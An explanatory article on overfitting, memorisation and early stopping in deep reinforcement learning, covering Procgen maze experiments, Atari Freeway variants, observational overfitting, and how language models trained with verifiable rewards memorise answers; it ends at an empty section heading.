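# Memorisation and generalisation in deep reinforcement learning: overfitting to training environments and early stopping on a validation set

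## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to overfit?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn it the most reward. Deep RL uses a neural network to choose the actions. It has produced programs that play Atari games and control simulated robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. An agent overfits when it improves more in the situations it trained on than in new situations of the same kind. In the extreme case, it memorises: it recognises a maze from training and repeats the turns that worked there, but cannot solve any other maze. Early stopping is an old remedy for overfitting in machine learning. The developer holds some situations back from training, tests the agent on them from time to time, and keeps the version that did best.

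### A maze game with numbered mazes

The video game Maze can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as one of 16 games designed for studying generalisation. In Maze, a mouse moves up, down, left or right in search of a piece of cheese. A generator draws the mazes, which range from 3 by 3 cells to 25 by 25. A number called the seed fixes every choice that the generator would otherwise make at random, so seed 17 always gives the same maze and seed 18 gives a different one.

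The agent is the program that steers the mouse. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a probability for each move. An episode is one attempt at one maze, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in that episode. If reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward, the average return is the share of attempts that end at the cheese.

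An environment is one concrete instance of the task. If the task is solving mazes, each maze is a separate environment. An environment that a game's generator produces from a seed is also called a level. Many papers use "environment" for the whole game, but the narrow sense is more useful for discussing overfitting, because an agent can memorise one maze and still be poor at solving others.

Three training algorithms recur in this literature:

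- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.
- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to predict the return that will follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), common with language models, samples several answers to the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

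All three raise the return in the environments the developer supplies, without measuring how the agent performs in other mazes.

### Average return and the generalisation gap

Suppose the developer sets aside seeds 1 to 500 for training, 501 to 600 for validation and 601 to 1,600 for the test. For any such set of $N$ environments $e_1, \dots, e_N$, the score of a policy $\pi$ is its average return over the set:

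$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, e_i)$$

where $R(\pi, e_i)$ is the return that the policy earns on average in environment $e_i$. Over the three sets this gives $J_{\text{train}}$, $J_{\text{val}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$. The developer may consult $J_{\text{val}}$ as often as needed to choose between saved versions of the agent (checkpoints) or between settings. $J_{\text{test}}$ has one use, which is to report the result once every choice has been made. The generalisation gap is

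$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the same definition in a more general form, using an expectation over the distribution that the environments come from. The subtraction is reversed in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labelled with correct answers, because the aim there is to reduce error rather than increase reward.

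A small gap between training and test performance does not show that an agent has learned well. A mouse that wanders at random solves about as few training mazes as test mazes, so its gap is close to zero even though it has learned nothing. In some of their 16 games, Cobbe and colleagues found a small gap only because the agent did badly on both sets. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They do see a case for preferring an agent with a lower test score and a much smaller gap, because its training score better predicts how it will perform in a new setting. That may be sensible when comparing two algorithms for use somewhere unfamiliar, but it is not a sound way to choose between checkpoints of one agent, because the checkpoint with the widest gap can also be the best one in new mazes.

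### Why the split has to run between environments

In supervised learning, developers test for overfitting by holding back some of the examples. In RL, the agent plays many episodes in each maze, so a developer could hold back either episodes or whole mazes. Holding back only episodes does not work. Suppose the agent has trained for a thousand episodes in maze 17 and the developer scores it on ten new episodes in the same maze. No update to the network used those ten episodes, but the walls and the cheese have not moved, so the agent can get full marks by repeating a memorised list of turns.

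Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) explain in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that a simulator is a fixed program whose only source of variation is the random seed, so training and test data are separate only if their seeds are. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, they kept 100 seeds for testing, but the effect of the seed depends on the task. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a box, the seed changes the box's position but nothing about the arm, so a split by seed tests generalisation only to new box positions.

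A fixed list of moves can score well on many Atari games. An algorithm called Brute searches for a good sequence of joystick commands and plays it back without looking at the screen. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) note that in results published in 2015, Brute outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Their own maze experiments use separate pools of seeds for training and testing, so that an agent can't score well in testing just by replaying memorised moves.

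The same logic applies to language models. A model's sixteen answers to one mathematics problem are sixteen episodes in one environment, and a seventeenth would reveal little about how the model handles other problems.

### Three patterns under one name

Researchers use "overfitting" to describe at least three different patterns that training can follow. The invented figures below show the percentage of mazes solved at four successive checkpoints, with the same training scores in each case.

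| Pattern | Mazes | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, test reward still rising | Training | 30 | 60 | 85 | 98 |
| | Test | 25 | 40 | 52 | 60 |
| Gap, test reward level | Training | 30 | 60 | 85 | 98 |
| | Test | 25 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Gap, test reward falling | Training | 30 | 60 | 85 | 98 |
| | Test | 25 | 45 | 38 | 30 |

A developer cannot tell these three agents apart from their training scores alone, but the right decision differs for each. While test reward is still rising, the last checkpoint is the best one despite its gap of 38 points, and stopping at checkpoint 2 to keep the gap small would lose 20 points of test reward. Where test reward has levelled off, further training wastes computing time but doesn't harm the agent's performance in new mazes. An earlier checkpoint beats the last one, by 15 points, only where test reward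 falls. Overtraining means training past the point at which held-out performance stops improving, so it covers the level and falling cases but not the rising one.

Published definitions differ on which of these cases count as overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measures overfitting by the gap itself, so by its standard all three agents overfit. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, which is about supervised learning, describes the falling case, where the network appears to improve while its error on unseen examples has begun to rise. A report that an agent "overfits" therefore does not by itself establish that stopping earlier would have helped it.

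With long training, test reward sometimes holds steady and sometimes falls, and both can happen in the same study. In the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it fell for a few agents that had small training sets and held steady for many others. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, saw both patterns in a single Atari game, depending on which altered version of the game they used for the test.

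### New draws, altered versions and different domains

The meaning of a held-out score also depends on where the held-out environments come from. The mildest test uses new environments drawn from the same generator. Mazes 601 to 1,600 follow the same rules as mazes 1 to 500 and differ from them only by chance, so if each set is large enough to be representative, a difference in score between them is almost entirely due to overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues rely on this when they use the gap to measure overfitting in CoinRun, a platform game with about four billion possible seeds.

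A harder test is to run the agent on altered versions of its training environment, such as mazes with differently coloured walls or mazes larger than any in training. Atari cartridges came with such variants built in, as game modes and difficulty settings, and Farebrother and colleagues used them as held-out environments. They trained DQN on the default version of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. It scored 31.4 points there, averaged over five runs. The same agent scored 15.8 in a version where the only change is that some cars speed up and slow down.

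Some of that drop may not be overfitting, since the altered game could simply be harder. Training a fresh agent in the altered version for the same length of time helps separate the two effects. In Freeway the fresh agent scored 29.9, so greater difficulty explains perhaps 1.5 of the 15.6 points lost, and the rest comes from training on the original version. In another version, with buses, more traffic and higher speeds, the default agent scored 0.2, but a fresh agent scored only 4.8 (with wide variation between runs), so most of the 31-point gap would have existed without overfitting.

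A domain shift is a systematic difference between the environments an agent trained on and those it meets later. The standard example is the move from simulator to physical robot. An agent that learned in drawn mazes might have to steer a robot down a real corridor, with shadows, reflections and wheels that slip. It may fail there without having memorised any training maze, because its training did not prepare its network for shadows. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "within-task" generalisation, where the same simulator produces the training and test episodes, from "out-of-task" generalisation, where the simulator's settings change. The distinction matters for validation because $J_{\text{val}}$ predicts performance only in environments like those in the validation set.

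### Early stopping, and why RL long did without it

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it fits the noise in its training data along with the underlying pattern. For example, if a few noisy measurements lie near a smooth curve, a very flexible formula can pass close to all of them and still be badly wrong in between. A large neural network is that flexible, and over a long training run it tends to learn the broad regularities before the accidents of its particular examples. Early stopping tries to halt training after the first and before the second. Dodier's *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks* traces its use with neural networks to 1990 papers by Morgan and Bourlard and by Weigend, Huberman and Rumelhart.

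Prechelt describes the basic version of early stopping. The developer splits the examples into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one. The network learns only from the training set. After every few passes through it, the developer measures the error on the validation set to estimate the error in real use. If the validation error is higher than at the previous check, the developer stops training and keeps the weights from the previous check.

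This rule suits smoother validation curves than real training produces. In one of Prechelt's runs, which trained a small network to classify types of glass, the validation error fell and rose again 16 times before severe overfitting began at about the 400th pass. The error was lowest at pass 205, but the basic rule would have stopped training at one of the early rises. Prechelt's better rules stop only after stronger evidence of a lasting rise, then restore the weights with the lowest validation error so far. Over 1,296 training runs, the slower rules improved generalisation by about 4% on average but took about four times as long.

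A small validation set adds further randomness to early stopping. Dodier took one training run of a simple linear model and simulated 1,000 validation sets of 20 examples each. With 701 of them, the rule stopped training partway through. With 288, the validation error rose from the start, so the rule would have allowed no training, and with 11 it never rose. The benefit of early stopping also depends on the amount of training data. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) showed mathematically that when examples are very plentiful, early stopping gains little even for someone who knows the ideal moment to stop. Their case for early stopping is strongest when data are limited. An RL agent trained on 500 mazes plausibly has limited data in this sense, whereas one that gets a new maze in every episode does not.

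The method seems easy to apply to RL, with held-out mazes in place of held-out examples and average return in place of error, but for a long time few people did so. RL developed around the problem of an agent that keeps learning in one environment and tries to collect as much reward there as it can, a problem with no separate test stage. Its standard benchmarks kept that form. Developers trained an agent on an Atari game or a simulated robot and then reported its score on the same game or robot. The training and test sets were identical, so the gap between training and test performance was zero by definition. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that RL researchers seldom used the standard remedies for overfitting because, with no gap to measure, the remedies had no visible benefit. Whiteson and colleagues proposed separate training and test environments in 2011, but in 2018 Zhang and colleagues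 wrote that even popular tasks like Atari still had no standard protocol. Kirk and colleagues later argued that testing on held-out seeds should become the norm for all of RL, with testing in the training environment as a special case.

Cobbe and colleagues tested what the old practice can hide by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as an Atari game presents them. In most of the 16 games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, which the usual scoring would have counted as progress. When the experimenters then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

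## How much can agents memorise?

If an agent scores well on a fixed sequence of levels but has learned almost nothing about the game, it must have stored something about those levels. In 2018, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues measured how much a deep RL agent can store in this way. Their small networks are now outdated, but researchers who tested language models for memorisation in 2026 used the same basic method of training on deliberately wrong rewards.

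### The maze experiments

Each maze is a grid containing five objects: two diamonds that give a reward of 1 each, two hazards that give −1 each, and a key that gives 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent also receives −1 if it has not taken the key within 200 steps, and −0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible return is 2.1 in every maze, and an agent that moves at random tends to finish below zero. The three variants are Basic, an empty room of 9 by 9 cells; Blocks, a 13 by 13 room with eight scattered obstacles; and Tunnel, a 13 by 13 room with internal walls that form corridors.

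The agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm in which several workers play separate copies of the game and send updates to one shared network. Four workers played training mazes. A fifth, the test worker, regularly copied the latest network and used it to play held-out mazes, but sent no updates back, so the network learned nothing from those mazes. This produced a test curve to compare with each training curve.

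Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, for up to about a billion steps. They ran 20 training jobs per setting, with varied network designs, and reported the best few by training reward. These agents reached the maximum training reward in all three variants and at every training-set size, but their scores in held-out mazes ranged from below zero to perfect. In the Basic variant, the top three agents averaged −0.1 in held-out mazes after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

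Overtraining lowered test reward in a few agents with small training sets. But many others, especially those with larger sets, memorised their training mazes without getting any worse in new ones.

### Rewards that an agent can only memorise

A perfect training score in ordinary mazes does not reveal how much the agent has memorised, because an agent that has learned to collect diamonds and avoid hazards would also score 2.1. The researchers therefore made the rule unreliable, as follows:

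1. For each object in a training maze, reverse the sign of its reward with probability $p$. A diamond may now cost points and a hazard may earn them.
2. Use the maze's number as the seed for these reversals, so that maze 17 has the same ones every time the agent meets it.
3. Rescale the rewards so that the best possible return is still 2.1, and redraw the signs if every object has come out negative.
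4. Leave the test mazes as they were.

At $p = 0.5$ an object's appearance doesn't predict its reward. The agent can score well in a training maze only by recognising the maze and recalling which of its objects give positive reward, so high training reward must come from memorisation. The design also guarantees poor test reward. The table shows the results in Basic mazes for the top three agents with convolutional networks. Each cell gives training reward first, then test reward.

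| Training mazes | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

The agents memorised training sets of up to 1,000 mazes almost completely. A thousand mazes with five objects each contain about 5,000 arbitrary signs, and the agents still earned 2.0 out of 2.1. With 10,000 Basic mazes, training reward dropped to 1.2, so the agents reached their capacity somewhere between those two sizes. The shortfall was larger in Tunnel mazes, but the agents still scored well above chance on their training levels. Network size explains at least part of the limit, since larger convolutional networks reached 1.6 on the same 10,000 Basic mazes.

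In the column for $p = 0.2$, where a rule exists but has exceptions, going from 1,000 mazes to 10,000 lowered training reward from 2.0 to 1.6 and raised test reward from 1.1 to 1.5. A plausible explanation is that the larger set contained too many exceptions to memorise, so the agents relied more on the rule.

A network can memorise more and still generalise better, as a comparison of network types in the same study shows. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it responds to a diamond in the same way wherever the diamond lies. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position. After training on 100 ordinary Basic mazes, the larger convolutional agents scored 1.4 in new mazes and the fully connected agents scored 0.9. The larger convolutional agents also memorised more, scoring 1.6 on 10,000 mazes with random rewards, against 1.3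 for the fully connected agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on whether the network's built-in biases suit the task. A convolutional network suits the ordinary mazes because a diamond's value there does not depend on its position.

### Random rewards in simulated control

A separate team, Amy Zhang and colleagues, ran a similar test on continuous control in the same year. One of their tasks was Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They divided the possible states into three equal bins. For each bin, with probability $p$, they multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1. Each training seed had its own fixed multipliers.

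In Cartpole, agents trained on one seed learned the random reward, even at $p = 1$. Agents trained on 100 seeds instead learned the true reward as long as some of it remained, and their performance collapsed at $p = 1$. The results for 1 and 100 seeds differed similarly in Thrower, the ball-throwing task. Cartpole is weaker evidence than Thrower because a policy that keeps the pole up to collect random positive reward will also do well on the original task.

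The team attributes the failure at 100 seeds to limited capacity. The 1,000 memorised mazes cast some doubt on this explanation, although the networks, algorithms and lengths of training all differed. Another likely reason is that the agent could not tell the seeds apart. A Cartpole agent observes four numbers, the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. Episodes from different seeds soon pass through nearly identical states but require different actions there. In a maze, by contrast, the agent sees the layout at every step.

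Another experiment by the same team fits this explanation. The agent moved a small window over a hidden picture of a handwritten digit and had to name the digit. When the experimenters assigned random labels to 10,000 pictures, the agent memorised them all once it had a larger network. Each picture was distinctive enough for the agent to recognise it and recall its label.

### What agents latch on to

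In the maze study, Zhang and colleagues also traced the paths of individual agents. One agent, trained on only 10 Tunnel mazes, collected the diamonds efficiently in one of those mazes, but when the researchers started it from a different spot in the same maze, it spent all 200 steps trapped in a corner. They describe its memory as a "soft" lookup table that covered the routes it had practised and the area around them. The agent could recover from an occasional wrong step, which is one reason added randomness can fail to expose memorisation.

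Another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with purely random rewards, had also memorised which objects gave rewards. But it could reach them from unfamiliar starting points, so it had learned to navigate as well. These hand-picked examples show what can happen, not how often. They do show that an agent can memorise useless details and still learn a skill that carries over to new situations.

Richer images give agents easier cues to memorise than the layout of a maze. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for horizontal progress, until they reached a reward of 5,000. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent's choices highlighted the scoreboard, the timer, and background clouds and textures. The team then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and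 it also reached 5,000. If the game unfolds the same way each time and the agent repeats its moves, each timer reading always coincides with the same obstacle, so the agent can learn when to jump without seeing the obstacle.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the visible scoreboard had probably lowered test reward somewhat. But the gain was only about a tenth, and test reward stayed far below 5,000, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

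Song and colleagues also explain in mathematical terms why training does not remove such cues. Let $s$ be the true state of the game. Part of the picture, $f(s)$, depicts it in the same way in every level. Another part, $g_\theta(s)$, depicts it in a way peculiar to level $\theta$, as a background does. In their simplest model, everything is linear and the agent trains on a single level. Suppose that the weights $K_f$ recover the best action from the first part alone, and that $K_g$ recover it from the second. Then the action

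$$a = \alpha K_f\, f(s) + (1-\alpha) K_g\, g_\theta(s)$$

is also the best one, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Training reward is the same for all these mixtures, but only $\alpha = 1$ is safe in a new level, where $g_\theta$ changes and $K_g$ no longer fits it. For a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, does not eliminate the level-specific part. In simulations, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

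Agents can also memorise levels that come in a fixed order. In the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues with a fixed sequence, every episode started at the first level. The agent moved on when it completed a level, and the episode ended at its first failure. The number of levels was unlimited, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any of the 16 games. They practised the first level in every episode and the later ones much less often, so they effectively trained on about 20 levels at most. Such a small training set makes it less surprising that almost nothing carried over when the levels came in random order. In the maze study, training on 10 levels had not been enough for agents to generalise even in an empty room.

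### Why the best policy in training can be a poor one in a new maze

So far the trouble has been that the network stores details where it could have found a rule. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, identify a further problem, which comes from the objective itself. A limited set of training environments leaves several possibilities open about how a new one works. Even if the screen displays everything relevant, the agent may not have seen enough examples to interpret it, and so cannot tell which of those possibilities it faces. Ghosh and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more evidence would remove. If $D$ is the evidence from training and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ are the environments compatible with it, the expected return in a new environment is

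$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \sum_i P(M_i \mid D)\, J_{M_i}(\pi).$$

The best policy is the one that maximises this average. It can differ from the best policy for every environment in the sum.

Suppose an agent is a mouse facing three doors, with cheese behind one of them. A symbol on the wall determines which door it is, and the mouse has memorised the symbols in all its training mazes. Each wrong door costs 1 point, after which the mouse may try again, up to 20 times in all. The mouse then enters a new maze with an unfamiliar symbol. Given the training mazes, the cheese is behind door 1 with probability 0.5, door 2 with probability 0.3 and door 3 with probability 0.2. The three possible environments look the same to the mouse.

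| What the agent does with an unfamiliar symbol | Average return in the new maze |
|---|---|
| Opens door 1 every time | −10.0 |
| Opens a door at random each time | −2.0 |
| Opens doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 each time | −1.9 |
| Tries door 1, then door 2, then door 3 | −0.7 |

The first policy succeeds at once half the time and loses 20 points the other half, for an average of −10. The last loses 1 point with probability 0.3 and 2 points with probability 0.2, for an average of −0.7. The third is the best policy for an agent that doesn't remember its earlier tries. Ghosh and colleagues show that its probabilities should be proportional to the square roots of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

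An agent using any of these four policies could open the correct door immediately in every training maze, so training reward cannot be used to tell them apart. Standard RL favours the first kind of behaviour because the best policy in the training mazes is always to commit to one door. Committing to door 1 would also be best in the new maze if the mouse had only one try. Ordinary supervised classification allows only one try, so the problem does not arise there.

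Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a task in which agents label pictures of clothing and lose 1 point for each wrong guess. When a DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures guessed wrong, it repeated the same label until the episode ended. Two modified agents matched its training performance but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other used a process of elimination.

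They also construct a case where the best action in a new environment is never the best in any known one. In maze terms, suppose one corridor leads to cheese worth 1 point and another to a trap worth −2, and the mouse may enter one corridor or stay put for 0. In every training maze, a sign shows the mouse which corridor to take, so staying put is never the best choice. In a new maze with an unreadable sign, each corridor is equally likely to hold the trap and is worth −0.5 on average. The mouse should therefore stay put, which training never rewarded.

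On this account, an agent that has memorised its levels can do worse in new ones than an agent that acts at random. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 levels of Maze, test return declined during training and ended below that of the initial random policy. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured chance performance directly and trained PPO agents on 200 levels of several games from Procgen, the suite that Cobbe and colleagues introduced. In Heist, where the reward for each level is either 10 or 0, the agents averaged 6.94 on training levels after 25 million steps, against 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels they averaged 3.00, against 3.15 for random play, so their gain over chance was confined to the training levels.

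Keshari also compared sampling each action from the network's probabilities with always taking the most probable action, using the same networks after 8 million steps. In unseen levels of Miner, sampling scored 5.93 and taking the most probable action scored 0.60, while random play scored 1.17. That looks like the mouse which keeps opening door 1. But taking the most probable action also did badly on Miner's training levels, where it scored about 1.2 against about 7.5 for sampling, so uncertainty about new levels cannot be the whole explanation. In Fruitbot, another of the games, taking the most probable action did better than sampling. The theory establishes that training on few environments can produce harmful commitment, but we cannot tell from these results how much of the usual gap it accounts for.

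### Memorised answers in language models

A maze agent starts with random weights, so everything it has memorised comes from its RL training. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before RL begins, and that text may include the problems later used to test it. This matters for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

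In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards noticeably improved the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the Qwen model must have gained from something it already had. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues, who found evidence that Qwen2.5 had been trained on benchmark problems before RL. When they generated new arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced sustained gains, but random or incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that during training with uninformative rewards, the contaminated model assigned higher probability to the answers but lower probability to the wording of the problems. RL can apparently bring out answers that a model memorised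 earlier.

RL training can also add memorised answers itself. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the random-reward maze experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced the correct answers to up to 90% of 2,048 training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to each. For a Llama model trained on mathematics, the training reward curve hardly changed however many answers were wrong, but performance on held-out problems suffered once half were wrong. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science earned less training reward as the errors increased, but kept their gains on held-out problems with up to 70% of the answers wrong. The maze agents had shown a similar contrast at $p = 0.2$, where lower training reward went with better test reward. However, the new test is a weaker measure of raw capacity, because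 the model already tended to give the false answers.

Rahman and colleagues also trained models on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 updates, and its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 percentage points by then. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates and gained 29.7 points. A language model used as a judge rated Llama's correct answers as supported by the preceding reasoning much less often than Qwen's. The researchers interpret Llama's fast rise in reward as a sign of memorisation. Some of Qwen's advantage on MATH-500 may be recall of material learned before RL, but a further experiment without Qwen also linked a slower rise in reward to better generalisation. After additional training on mathematical text and worked solutions, a Llama model's reward rose more slowly and its gains carried over to new problems.

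Wrong answers do not enter memory in RLVR as easily as they do in supervised learning, where every wrong label pulls on the network. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, explain why. GRPO weights each of the $K$ answers it samples by its advantage,

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r_k$ is the reward of answer $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the answer key is wrong. If none of eight sampled answers matches it, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If one answer matches, $\mu$ is 0.125 and $\sigma$ is about 0.33, so the matching answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4. Training then makes the wrong answer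 more probable. A model can memorise a false answer in this way only if it sometimes gives that answer already.

The effect of wrong answers also depends on how long training lasts. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with half of the answer key wrong and tracked how often its most common answer was correct. At first, accuracy rose at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong keys, because what the model learned from the problems with right keys also helped it with the others. Later, accuracy kept improving on the problems with right keys and lagged on the rest. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained on noisy answers showed signs of collapse after 400 steps when tested on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while a model trained on clean answers continued to improve.

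## When does test reward fall as training continues?

Many of the maze agents that memorised their training levels got no worse in new ones, so memorisation does not by itself make test reward fall. Test reward falls only when further training damages behaviour that the agent needs in the test environment. The clearest early evidence of such damage comes from the road-crossing game Freeway.

### The Freeway curves

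Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default game for 50 million frames, saving a checkpoint every 500,000 frames. They ran each checkpoint for 100 episodes in three altered versions of the game. Two were described earlier, one with changing speeds and one with heavy traffic and buses. The third has the same heavy traffic and also sends the chicken back to the start after a collision, whereas the default game knocks it back only one lane.

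The score in the default game rose from 3.0 after 10 million frames to 31.4 at the end of training. In the version with changing speeds, the score rose and then levelled off. In both versions with heavy traffic, it rose at first and then fell almost to zero. The table gives the final scores.

| Version of Freeway | Same action throughout | DQN | DQN with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (training) | 23.0 | 31.4 | 25.9 |
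| Changing speeds | 7.5 | 15.8 | 20.6 |
| Heavy traffic | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Heavy traffic, back to start after a collision | 4.2 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

The "same action" column gives the best score possible from pressing one button for the whole game, which in Freeway means walking straight up regardless of traffic. In heavy traffic, the fully trained agent scored lower than this policy, so whatever it had learned beyond walking up was harmful there. When the cars' speeds changed, it scored twice as much as that policy, so some of its skill at dodging cars carried over.

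If overfitting caused the falls, making it harder for the network to overfit should reduce them. Farebrother and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two standard forms of regularisation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network cannot depend on a few of them. L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. With both, scores in the altered versions kept rising through most of training, and all three final scores were higher, but the score in the default game was lower.

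Several details weaken this result. In heavy traffic the regularised agent scored hardly more than the blind policy, so regularisation may have preserved a simple habit without teaching the agent to handle buses. The researchers also chose the strength of regularisation partly by comparing scores in two of the altered versions, which inflates the final results. Regularisation also did not help in every game, and it lowered the score from 43.4 to 31.0 in a version of Breakout that hides the bricks until the ball hits them.

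The Freeway agents had not simply memorised a fixed list of moves. Throughout the experiments, the emulator had a one-in-four chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, so a memorised list would soon have stopped matching the traffic. But the tests used altered games rather than new games drawn from a single generator, so they show only that the agents specialised in one version of Freeway.

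### Why further training can do harm

A training update moves the network's weights $\theta$ in a direction that should raise training reward. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, the change in test reward is approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{test}} \approx \eta\, \nabla J_{\text{test}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla J_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The dot product is positive when changes that increase training reward also increase test reward. It is usually positive early in training, because the chicken has to walk up in every version of the game. Once the agent has learned what the environments have in common, the remaining gains come from details of the training environments. If those details don't matter in the test environments, the product is close to zero and test reward levels off. Test reward falls only if the product is negative, which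 means that changes that increase training reward make the agent worse in the test environments.

Farebrother and colleagues give a similar explanation for Freeway, suggesting that the agent first learned to play the game and then refined its policy for the default version. Walking straight up already earns 23.0 points in that version. The last eight points probably depend on timing each step to the default traffic, and the same timing could put the chicken in front of a bus when the traffic is different.

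Updating a network on one state can change its behaviour in others, and the size of this effect depends on the network and can change during training. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by updating a network on one state at a time and recording how its predictions changed for the others. An update shifts many predictions together if the network generalises broadly, but only the prediction for the updated state if the network works like a lookup table. In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN became more like a lookup table within the first 5 million frames.

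Lyle and colleagues attribute the change to temporal-difference learning, in which a network learns to predict future reward partly from its own predictions for later states. Early in training, the targets it learns from differ sharply between neighbouring states, so the network learns to treat those states as distinct. If it also separates training states from new ones, late training would neither help nor harm performance much in new environments, which fits a plateau in test reward better than a fall.

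#### Incidental cues

Test reward may fall because continued training makes the network rely more on irrelevant parts of the image. Song and colleagues found agents relying on the scoreboard and the background. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified a reason why common algorithms encourage this. PPO trains the policy alongside a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current state. In agents that play from images, the two usually share most of their network.

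Two levels of the Procgen game Ninja illustrate the problem. Both open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and in both the correct move is to go right. A trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The reward for finishing is 10, but the algorithm discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, the opening position is worth $10 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 7.9$ in the short level and $10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.1$ in the long one. The openings differ visibly only in background colour, which is black in one level and blue in the other, so the network has to associate the colours with the lengths of the levels to predict the values correctly. The policy then uses features that include the colour, which gives no useful information in a new level.

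Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with more accurate value predictions did worse on unseen levels. This is weak evidence that accurate value predictions harm generalisation, because training on fewer levels makes values easier to memorise and also harms generalisation for other reasons. In a stronger test, they gave the value function its own network and also changed what the policy network predicts. Together, these changes raised the average score over the 16 Procgen games by 31% on training levels and 62% on test levels, relative to PPO. The value function may keep fitting the lengths of levels after the policy has become good, which could cause test reward to fall late in training. But Raileanu and Fergus measured value accuracy only in finished agents, not during training.

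#### Lasting effects of early training data

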